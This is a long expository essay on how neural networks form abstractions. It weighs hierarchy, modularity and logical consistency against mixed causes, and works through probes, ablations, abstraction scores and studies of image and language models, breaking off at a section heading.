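# The pattern-of-patterns problem: whether hierarchy, modularity and logical consistency explain how learned systems form abstractions

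## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers. People choose the network's overall shape and the procedure that adjusts the numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, says that people specify how networks learn but not what they learn.

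Trained networks nonetheless end up with something that looks like concepts. Very different photographs of dogs produce a shared response inside an image classifier, and later stages build on that response. An abstraction here is an internal state or direction that stands for what many different inputs share and works the same way across contexts. Why do abstractions form? One answer is that they result from networks organising what they learn into hierarchies, separate modules and mutually consistent rules. Another is that they have a mixture of causes, only some of which involve this kind of order. "Pattern-of-patterns problem" is a label for this question, not an established technical term.

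### Inside a small network

For example, a network might sort pictures into "red" and "blue". Each picture shows a red or blue circle or square and enters the network as a list of pixel values. The network calculates in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. One layer's activations are the next layer's input, and the last layer produces a score that is positive for red and negative for blue.

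The weights start out random, so the first scores are no better than guesses. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the scores are on a batch of labelled pictures. Calculus then gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*, to *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this process thousands of times, and no part of it specifies colour, shape, hierarchy or rules.

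Suppose that the trained network has a middle layer of just two units. The pair of activations that a picture produces there is its representation, and one can plot it as a point, or vector, on a sheet of paper. In an invented case, tidier than any real one, the values might be these:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −1 |
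| Blue square | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Unit 1 is an abstraction of colour, since it takes the same value for red whatever the shape. Unit 2 tracks shape, which the task never required. This can easily happen. Random starting weights pass on some information about shape. If the last layer gives unit 2 a weight of zero, the gradient for the weights feeding unit 2 is also zero, so training does not change them.

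### Present and used

A probe is a small classifier, typically linear, that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that keeping probes simple matters because success is otherwise trivial. A shape probe on the colour sorter only has to answer "square" when unit 2 is positive. It is right every time, so the activations contain information about shape.

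An ablation removes or replaces part of the activity to find out what depends on it. Setting unit 2 to zero for every picture still leaves all four in the right bin. Setting unit 1 to zero instead makes every score zero, so the sorting is no better than guessing. The network uses colour but not shape, although probes read both perfectly. "Use" here means only that the output depends on the information.

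The same gap shows up in real networks. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers have read the correct answer off a language model's internal activity even when the model's output was wrong. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes did well on properties that the model did not need for its task. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from the representations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. According to Truong's *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

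Ablations also have difficulties. Rotating the four points in the table by 45 degrees makes each unit carry a blend of colour and shape. Zeroing either unit then leaves two of the four pictures with a score of zero, and the researcher has to find and remove a direction that runs across both units. An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for selective edits that change the targeted information without corrupting the rest.

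*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes and interventions on two models that handle both images and text. Probes were informative in both models. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction produced a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, the same kind of intervention produced an effect of −7.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a broader intervention on 16 directions was not selective either. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general capacity. Information may therefore be present even when ablating it has no selective effect, and a probe may find information that the network doesn't need.

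### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "pattern of patterns" goes back at least to *Mind and Nature* (Bateson, 1979). The anthropologist Gregory Bateson put a cooked crab in front of a class of art students and asked them to show that it had once been alive. They noticed that one claw was bigger than the other but that both had the same parts. Bateson went on to distinguish three orders of connection. First-order connections come from comparing the parts of one crab, second-order connections from comparing a crab with a lobster or a man with a horse, and third-order connections from comparing those two comparisons. He called the pattern that connects living things a metapattern, or "a pattern of patterns."

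Bateson's levels, though, were comparisons of comparisons, not parts that made up wholes. He also did not think that logic connected the levels. He argued that logic is a poor tool for describing organisms because it produces paradoxes when applied to circular chains of cause. Volk, Bloom and Richards (2007), in *Toward a science of metapatterns*, later developed the idea into more of an explanation, arguing that the same patterns recur in biology, culture and thought because they are common solutions to the same functional problems.

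The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar words for something more mechanical. His 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* set out a "pattern recognition theory of mind", in which the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy. Some respond to the strokes of a letter, others to letters, and others to whole words. An excerpt, *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), describes the knowledge in the neocortex as "deeply nested patterns of patterns".

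Kurzweil believed firmly in a hierarchy of nested patterns, but he did not expect it to produce logical consistency. He proposed giving an artificial brain a separate "critical-thinking module" to scan its ideas for contradictions, because he thought human brains lack one and people can therefore hold inconsistent thoughts "with equanimity".

### The orderly view

The most careful precursor of the orderly view is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, who worked on organisations and early AI, defined a hierarchy as a system of subsystems, each of which is itself hierarchic, down to some lowest level. He argued that hierarchies should be common, using the example of two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. One adds part after part, and any interruption makes the unfinished watch fall to pieces. The other makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins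 ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so an interruption loses little work. If the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, an unbroken run of 1,000 parts succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts, and a run of ten parts about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

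Simon's other idea was near-decomposability. An example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach roughly the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently, and over long ones only its average temperature affects the others. Near-decomposability is close to modularity, in which different functions depend on separable parts. Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* describes Simon's paper as interweaving hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability, which may be one reason people so often assume that the three occur together.

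Deep learning seemed to supply the evidence. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus developed ways of visualising what the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded to. Early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. The idea that each layer learns more abstract features than the last became the standard picture of deep networks through the 2010s. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an essay he called extremely speculative, Olah extended this picture into a hope that the features inside large models, however numerous, will turn out to have an organisation of their own. In cognitive science, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structure separate from its content.

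Put together as an argument, the orderly view has four premises:

1. Learned abstractions form hierarchies, whether of parts (a sentence contains phrases) or of kinds (animals include birds).
2. They are modular, so that one can damage the machinery for one function and spare another.
3. They are logically consistent: what the network represents as true obeys relations such as negation and conjunction.
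4. These properties explain why the abstractions form.

The conclusion is that anyone who understood hierarchy, modularity and consistency would understand how learned systems form abstractions. This conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which doesn't follow from the other three, because a network could have all this organisation as a by-product.

Simon's parable might supply the missing support by explaining why hierarchies get built at all, but it's less clear that it applies to gradient descent, because half-trained weights don't fall to pieces when training pauses. Another of Simon's examples seems closer. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about fifty billion billion random tries to open, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The gradient supplies something like a click for every weight at every step, whether or not the weights form a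 hierarchy. These clicks are imperfect because the best value of one weight depends on the others, so stable intermediate pieces could still speed up learning. Establishing that they do would take experiments on networks.

### Mixed principles

The rival view starts from the fact that training only lowers the loss. Training can produce any mechanism that lowers the loss and is reachable in small steps from the current weights, and several partial mechanisms may lower it as well as a single general one. A network might learn a shared rule for common cases, memorise some rare ones, and rely on a coincidence in the data for others (if most of the red shapes in training happened to be large, size would help to sort them). What the network learns depends on the statistics of the data, but also on the architecture, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of available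 units. A stack of layers also has some hierarchy whatever the network learns, because later activations are computed from earlier ones.

On this view there is real order in places, but no single rule produces it, and each abstraction needs its own explanation. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel raised a similar objection to Kurzweil, saying that the brain probably has many more algorithms than the one Kurzweil describes. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, recalled that hierarchy "came under pressure" once people began applying complexity theory to real organisations. If the mixed view is right, it would also be unsurprising for two networks to behave identically while one of them has fractured representations.

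The weakness of the several-causes view is that it can fit almost any finding after the fact. To make a definite claim, it has to specify the cause of a given abstraction and predict where the order will stop. The orderly view is easier to refute, because a well-studied abstraction that formed without hierarchy, modularity or consistency would count directly against the fourth premise, at least as a general claim.

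### Explaining formation

The two sides could agree on the results of every probe and ablation, and so agree that a structure is present in a network and that the network uses it, yet still disagree about whether it explains why an abstraction formed. That explanation is a claim about the history of training, so testing it requires experiments on training. For the colour sorter, one could train a hundred copies with unit 2 held at zero from the start. If they learned colour just as well, the original network would still separate colour from shape, but that separation would not be why it learned colour.

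Truong's results give some reason to doubt that a good description of a finished or half-finished network can replace such experiments. Truong trained small networks on addition modulo 97 (add two numbers, keep the remainder after dividing by 97) and saved copies along the way. Truong then disturbed each copy by tripling, for 200 steps, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, and observed how training continued. The reactions were highly reproducible, and fifteen measurements of the weights, representations and gradients helped predict them within a training run. When Truong matched copies across independently trained runs, the measurements appeared to have a 16.1% advantage over simpler ones, but 30% of placebo versions, in which the extra information had been shuffled between runs, did as well or better. The study covers one task and one small architecture, and it concerns how training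 continues, not how abstractions arise, so it bears on the question only indirectly.

### Whether the method puts the structure there

Simon raised a worry that applies to every instrument in this field. People may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because they don't notice the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth" and left the rest open. Bateson similarly wondered whether ideas really occur in chains or scholars impose the chains on them.

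Olah gives a concrete example of the problem in neural networks. An image classifier contains a detector for dog heads, and the layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on that earlier layer can combine these to predict dog heads very accurately. The probe's success therefore suggests a dog-head detector one layer too early, and a researcher who expected one there will take this as confirmation. More powerful probes make this problem worse. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can succeed even on unstructured representations.

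To control for this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do well on that task only by memorising the labels, so the useful measure is how much better it does on the real property. Accuracy alone can still mislead. In a comparison by Voita and Titov that Truong cites, a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the random one, which looks like a small difference. The gap was much larger in the amount of information needed to encode the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one.

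The same caution applies to the structures in the orderly view's premises. A tree-fitting algorithm returns a tree for any set of points, even random ones, and a clustering algorithm returns clusters. The evidence is how much better the tree or clusters fit the network's representations than they fit shuffled data.

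## What counts as an abstraction inside a network

Researchers have defined abstraction precisely in at least three ways: as invariance, as compression, and as a direction that stays the same across contexts. The first unit of the colour sorter, which has one value for red pictures and another for blue ones, meets all three definitions. The definitions give different results in other cases, including a lookup table that gets every answer right.

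### Three definitions and a lookup table

A state is invariant to colour if changing a picture's colour doesn't change the state. A unit stuck at zero is invariant to every property, so a useful definition of a shape abstraction requires the state to change when the shape does, as well as being invariant to irrelevant properties.

The compression definition draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing. The description can include exceptions, so a row of alternating black and white bars with a few wrong dots still has a pattern. "Regular bars, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of every dot. By analogy, a network has an abstraction when it handles many inputs with something more compact than a separate entry for each.

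If the step in representation space from a red circle to a red square points the same way as the step from a blue circle to a blue square, the network has a shared direction for shape that doesn't depend on colour.

Now suppose that a network's middle layer is a lookup table with four units, and each of the four pictures turns on a different one. To sort by shape, the last layer gives a weight of +1 to the two units for squares and −1 to the two for circles. The answers are always right and invariant to colour. But the table compresses nothing. With a thousand colours it would need 2,000 units, whereas a rule about shape would need one. Changing a circle to a square also switches one pair of units for red pictures and a different pair for blue, so the two changes in activation are at right angles. A probe trained on all four pictures would identify shape perfectly, but a probe trained only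 on red pictures would learn nothing about the shape of blue ones.

A network can also compress its inputs without a shared direction. Suppose that unit 1 encodes colour, and that unit 2 is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for red circles and blue squares. These two numbers identify every picture as compactly as the original sorter's did, and multiplying them recovers the shape. But changing a circle to a square raises unit 2 for red pictures and lowers it for blue ones, so a shape probe trained on red pictures would get every blue picture wrong.

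A shared direction doesn't require the whole state to be invariant or compact. In the original sorter, red squares and blue squares have different representations, but the step between shapes is the same for both colors. Researchers also usually measure the step between averages over many pictures, so a network could store details of each picture without changing the result. A shared direction matters because it lets weights in the next layer that work for red pictures also work for blue ones.

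### The origin of the test in neuroscience

The direction test comes from work on monkeys by Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, 2020). They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys during a task with four images. On each trial, a monkey saw one image and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the mapping from images to responses and rewards changed for all four images without warning. The two mappings served as two contexts, which gave eight combinations of context and image. Nothing on the screen showed the context, but after seeing one or more images under the new mapping, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they had not yet seen under it.

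To test whether the neurons represented context the same way across conditions, the team trained a linear probe to distinguish the contexts in some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and measured its accuracy on the others. They called this accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance. If the eight conditions are at random points in the space of neural activity, a probe trained on all of them can still separate the contexts, but one trained on half of them performs at chance on the rest. A second measure, the parallelism score, is the cosine similarity between the directions that encode a variable in different sets of conditions.

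There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two equal groups, and each split is a possible variable. Decoders could read most of the 35 variables from all three brain areas, but very few of the variables generalised across conditions. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, context generalised well shortly before an image appeared. Just after the image appeared, a decoder could still read context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but generalisation was at chance.

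Bernardi and colleagues also found that when the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, but its margin of error was much larger and the change was not significant. The contrast suggests that the monkeys were using the geometry, but the evidence is limited because ordinary decoding may have fallen too.

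The same team then trained a small network to look at handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A decoder could recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four from the second hidden layer with near-perfect accuracy, but only parity and size generalised across conditions. A last layer could have been fitted to report any of the 35 splits, so a network can answer correctly about a variable without having formed an abstraction of it.

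*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) showed that learning several tasks at once is enough to produce this geometry in simple networks. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) then proved that the geometry is perfect in the last layer when the loss is at its lowest possible value. Actual networks seldom reach that value, so what happens during training remains an open question.

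### The abstraction score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out an answer for a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their pictures are the familiar red and blue squares and circles. Let **u**_red be the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and **u**_blue the same difference for blue. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity between them:

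α = (**u**_red · **u**_blue) / (‖**u**_red‖ ‖**u**_blue‖)

For example, each picture could have one coordinate of +1 or −1 for shape, another for colour, and a third equal to *h* times the product of the first two. The third is an interaction because it depends on the combination of shape and colour.

| Picture | Shape | Colour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | *h* |
| Red circle | −1 | 1 | −*h* |
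| Blue square | 1 | −1 | −*h* |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | *h* |

Subtracting the rows gives **u**_red = (2, 0, 2*h*) and **u**_blue = (2, 0, −2*h*). Their dot product is 4 − 4*h*², and each has a squared length of 4 + 4*h*², so α = (1 − *h*²)/(1 + *h*²). The score α is 1 with no interaction (*h* = 0), 0.6 at *h* = 0.5 and 0 at *h* = 1. At *h* = 1 all four points are equally far apart, as they are in the lookup table. Above *h* = 1 the score is negative.

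Yang and colleagues also derived how well a probe transfers. If a probe learns shape from red pictures, its error rate on blue ones is approximately Φ(−α‖**u**_blue‖/2σ), where σ is the spread of blue pictures of one shape along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting σ to 1 in the example gives these values:

| *h* | Abstraction score | Error on new red pictures | Error on blue pictures |
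|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 8% | 50% |

The interaction moves red squares further from red circles, so the probe becomes more accurate on red pictures and less accurate on blue ones. A researcher who tested the probe only on new red pictures would conclude that the lookup-table geometry represented shape best.

### Where training leads

The basic model is a linear network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. The first layer turns the input into a representation, and the second, the readout, turns the representation into outputs. The ratio ν is the squared length of the interaction signal divided by that of the shape signal, so ν = *h*² in the example. This ratio is ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets, which are the outputs the network is trained to produce. ν_y is 0 if the targets encode only shape and colour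 separately, and positive if they also encode whether a picture belongs to the group of red squares and blue circles.

Yang and colleagues proved that after unlimited training the score is

α = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* = √(ν_x ν_y)

If both ratios are 0.5, *r* is 0.5 and the score is one third. The inputs also had a score of one third, so training leaves the score unchanged. If ν_y is 0, *r* is 0 and the score is 1, however much interaction the inputs contain. If ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.125, *r* is 0.25 and the score is 0.6.

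The square root comes from how the parts of the representation grow. Let λ be the strength of one part, either shape or interaction, and let λ_x and λ_y be its strengths in the inputs and targets. Then

dλ/dt = 2γλλ_xλ_y/(1 + γλ)²

where γ is larger when the penalty on big readout weights is smaller. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential, so the part with the larger product λ_xλ_y quickly pulls ahead. That is normally shape, and the score rises. Once λ is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to λ_xλ_y/λ, which makes λ itself grow as the square root of λ_xλ_y times the elapsed time. The interaction then catches up until its strength relative to shape is √(ν_xν_y).

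So the score can overshoot its final value, by an amount that depends on the size of the random starting weights. If ν_xν_y is below 1 and the score starts below its final value, very small starting weights bring the score arbitrarily close to 1, and the time it stays there grows logarithmically as the starting weights get smaller. Large starting weights produce almost no overshoot. Two networks with the same data and the same final score could therefore have very different scores if a researcher stopped training both at the same earlier point.

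### Depth and nonlinearity

With *L* hidden layers, the ratio of interaction to signal in the last one ends up at ν_x^(1/(*L*+1)) × ν_y^(*L*/(*L*+1)), so adding layers gives more weight to the targets. In the intermediate case above, the score rises from 0.6 with one hidden layer to 0.70 with three and 0.75 with eight, approaching the targets' own score of 0.78. Depth only helps here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If they were less abstract, depth would lower the score.

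Non-linear functions mostly don't help. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that a unit's non-linear function multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. This holds for the S-shaped error function, for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and for ReLU's "leaky" variant. The choice of function also changes the result of training. Networks with the error function behave much like linear ones, while ReLU networks depend more on the inputs. Even when ν_y is 0, ReLU networks reach a perfect score only if ν_x is at most 1. Their score approaches −1 as the interaction comes to dominate the inputs.

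These results rest on strong assumptions. There are only two concepts, each with two values. The data are symmetric, so swapping red for blue or square for circle doesn't change the similarities between pictures. This symmetry lets shape, colour and interaction grow independently. The depth result also assumes that the layers grow in step, and there is no solution for deep non-linear networks.

The readout is also always the best possible one for the current representation, whereas in ordinary training it starts out useless and has to be learned. Yang and colleagues compared the two in simulations with 12 random starts. Abstraction peaked early with the always-optimal readout and followed a different path with the ordinary one, although the two were close later on. The law for the end of training is therefore more trustworthy than the details of the early overshoot.

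Some of the predictions hold in less idealized networks. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with ReLU units on images of coloured 3D shapes, using 20 random starts for each setting. Larger starting weights lowered the maximum score, and networks with more blocks of layers finished with higher scores. In the deepest networks, which had eight blocks, the score also rose from block to block.

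### DINOv3 and Gemma 4

The tests on large models are about nonlinearity. If nonlinear functions weaken abstraction, removing one should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a pretrained image model with 24 layers, by replacing the nonlinear function in one layer at a time with a function that passes its input through unchanged. The abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In the unmodified model, later layers already had higher scores than earlier ones.

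One study tested 18 concepts in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google. Each concept was translation from one language to another, represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Removing the non-linear function in the final block raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for every concept. Probes trained on half the pairs and tested on the other half improved from 94.4% to 95.3% on average. Only French–Spanish got worse, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

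The Gemma score of 0.207 may seem low next to a probe accuracy of 94%. It is low partly because it averages the cosine similarity over all 3,160 pairs of individual word differences, so peculiarities of single words lower it, whereas the four-picture score averages over many pictures first. Still, a probe can clearly be accurate when the individual differences are far from parallel.

The two experiments studied DINOv3 and Gemma only after training. They support the claim that nonlinearity weakens abstraction in a trained model, but they don't test whether the geometry of inputs and targets explains why these models formed their concepts.

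### The linear representation hypothesis and its exceptions

A formal version of the linear representation hypothesis also requires a concept to have a score of exactly 1. In the classic example, the step from "queen" to "king" should be parallel to the step from "woman" to "man" and point the same way. Researchers have reported linear directions for board positions in the game Othello, for longitude, and for whether a statement is true, and have extended the idea to general and specific categories.

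In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation in a language model lies along a line, and the second is that the model's state at any time is a sum of a few such representations. They disputed the first claim by showing that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week in order around a circle.

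If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the step from each day to the next is rotated about 51 degrees from the previous step. The cosine similarity between the Monday-to-Tuesday step and the Tuesday-to-Wednesday step is 0.62. For steps three days apart it is −0.90, and the average over all pairs of steps is −1/6. So no single direction represents "one day later", although the circle is a very compact way to represent it.

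A two-dimensional feature may just be two one-dimensional features, as with latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Real data rarely fit this definition exactly, so they measured how irreducible each group of features was. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

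They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give. In Mistral and Llama, moving the representation to another day's position on the circle, while replacing everything else with its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer did, at least in early layers. This is good evidence that the information on the circle can drive the answer, but weaker evidence about how the models do the arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues that found Llama adding in base 10 instead of using the circle.

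Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the representation towards Tuesday, as if the circle encoded continuous time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally strong push outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The weekdays behave more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle than like points in continuous time.

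In Gupta and colleagues' test on ordinary web text, the weekdays fit the shared-direction definition better. When the weekday at the end of a passage was swapped for each of the other six, the seven representations kept nearly the same arrangement from passage to passage. The surrounding text mostly moved them all together, which leaves the steps between them nearly unchanged. The step from Monday to Thursday should therefore have a high abstraction score across passages even though "one day later" does not, so whether the weekdays count as linear depends on which concept the researcher tests.

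*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) poses a broader challenge to the linear picture. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about topics such as feelings or typical situations, then measured how each word's representation moved. Each word moved in its own direction, and the most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. But the movements were far from random. By the paper's measure of spread, a typical word moved at roughly 40 to 50 degrees from the average direction, and movements in one model helped to predict those in another. These results seem to fit a shared direction with large corrections for each word better than a complete failure of the linear picture.

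### What this implies for the orderly view

Hierarchy and logical consistency are not needed to explain why an abstraction forms, at least in the small case of Yang and colleagues' linear model. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so it doesn't build complex patterns from simple ones, yet adding layers can raise the abstraction score. The model also doesn't represent general and specific categories or check statements for consistency. The interaction between shape and colour is the logical operation "exclusive or", and shape becomes less abstract when the network has to report this interaction as well.

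A defender of the orderly view could reply that the order comes from the data. When ν_y is 0, somebody has chosen labels that treat shape and colour as separate questions, and the network learns that separation. This seems right, and it may matter a lot for language models, whose target is the next word. But the explanation would then be that the network forms abstractions because its inputs and targets have a certain geometry, whether or not it organises what it learns.

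Modularity is harder to rule out. Shape and colour grow independently in the model, which resembles Simon's near-decomposability. But the symmetry assumption guarantees this independence, so the model can't show whether a network without it would fail to form the abstraction.

The theory also gives the mixed view the named causes and predictions it lacked. It specifies how input geometry, targets, depth, starting weights and the choice of non-linear function each affect the score, and these predictions could have failed in the convolutional networks. A more direct test would train otherwise identical networks with different values of ν_y and measure hierarchy and modularity alongside the score. If the score changed with ν_y while hierarchy and modularity stayed the same, they would be unlikely to be its cause.

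## Hierarchy of parts: building large patterns from small ones

In a hierarchy of parts, larger patterns consist of smaller ones, as sentences consist of phrases and phrases of words. In work on neural networks, "hierarchy" can mean the order of a network's layers, nested structure in the data, or a match between the two, in which successive layers represent larger and larger parts. Of these three, a network learns only the match, since its layers are ordered before training starts and sentences have phrases whether or not a network processes them.

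A network with many layers doesn't necessarily use them to build large patterns from small ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this kind of composition in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. If a model answers a question by combining intermediate results, it should use more layers for questions with more steps and handle the later steps in later layers. They found no evidence of either. In one test on simple arithmetic, they replaced the representation of a single token (a word or piece of a word) with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. Every token in the problem mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that, whichever step it belonged to. The second half of the layers mostly adjusted the prediction of the next token, and skipping them barely affected predictions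 of later tokens.

The layers in the first half seemed to build on each other's results, so the models probably do combine some smaller parts into larger ones. Many of the measurements used only ten maths problems. Still, a network's number of layers seems to be a poor guide to how many levels of parts it represents.

### Edges, textures, parts and objects

In the traditional account of image classifiers, early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then parts such as eyes or wheels, and finally whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of what AlexNet responded to fitted this account, but they didn't show that the network built its later detectors out of the earlier ones. In their 2020 project on what they called circuits, Olah and colleagues looked for this in the weights of another classifier. A unit that detected cars had positive weights from window detectors in the upper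 part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. This is good evidence that the network detected cars by combining their parts, at least in the units they chose to study.

Two results from 2019 had already suggested that classifiers could often do without such parts. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 classified the images by texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that processed small patches separately and added up the evidence, ignoring their positions. With 17-by-17-pixel patches, it did about as well as AlexNet.

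The texture result now looks weaker. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had spread the texture over the background as well as the object. The human participants in that earlier study had also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape. In the *Visual Anagrams* experiments, removing the background texture raised the networks' shape scores, although the shapes hadn't changed.

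Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs and removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them, but only 28% with 36 squares. The 20 human participants kept 76% with 36 squares.

The squares in the harder test were about 37 pixels wide, so this network seems to have needed patterns larger than that, but not the arrangement of large pieces into a whole object. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% with 36 squares, so training makes a big difference. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs very confidently, so the exact percentages may not carry over to harder images.

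### The Random Hierarchy Model

Nobody knows the true hierarchy of parts in a photograph, if there is one, which makes it hard to check whether a network's layers match it. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using artificial data called the Random Hierarchy Model.

The model generates strings of symbols from a label. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of *m* different groups of *s* symbols from the level below. A symbol's *m* groups are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. The expansion rules are chosen at random and then kept fixed, and no group can come from two different symbols. After *L* rounds of expansion the string has *s*^*L* symbols, and the network receives only this string and its label.

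Here is an invented grammar with pairs (*s* = 2), three synonyms per symbol (*m* = 3) and two levels (*L* = 2):

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Label 1 | AA, AB, BC |
| Label 2 | AC, BB, CA |
| A | xx, yz, zy |
| B | xy, yx, zz |
| C | xz, yy, zx |

One way to generate a string with label 1 is to choose AB, then expand A into yz and B into zz, which gives yzzz. Each label has 27 possible strings. A network whose layers matched this hierarchy would represent xx, yz and zy with the same internal state, one for A. That state would be an abstraction in the sense of invariance, and also in the sense of compression, because it would replace three entries with one.

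But A, B and C never appear in the training data. How could a network come to represent them? One way is to count how often each opening pair of letters occurs with each label:

| First two letters | Share of strings with label 1 |
|---|---|
| xx, yz, zy | 2/3 |
| xy, yx, zz | 1/2 |
| xz, yy, zx | 0 |

A comes first in two of the three expansions of label 1 and in one of the three expansions of label 2, so label 1 accounts for 2/3 of the expansions that start with A. All three of A's synonyms have this same share, because a pair of letters is related to the label only through the symbol that produced it. This resembles Simon's building, where only a room's average temperature affects the other rooms. Someone who grouped the pairs with equal shares would recover A, B and C without knowing they existed. They could then rewrite yzzz as AB, which is half as long, and repeat the procedure to get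 the label.

Gradient descent can do this kind of counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simple two-layer network whose input is a single group of letters. They showed that the first training step changes the network's response to each group by an amount that depends only on how often that group occurs with each label. The responses to synonyms therefore change by the same amount if there are enough examples for the counts to be accurate.

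### How many examples a network needs

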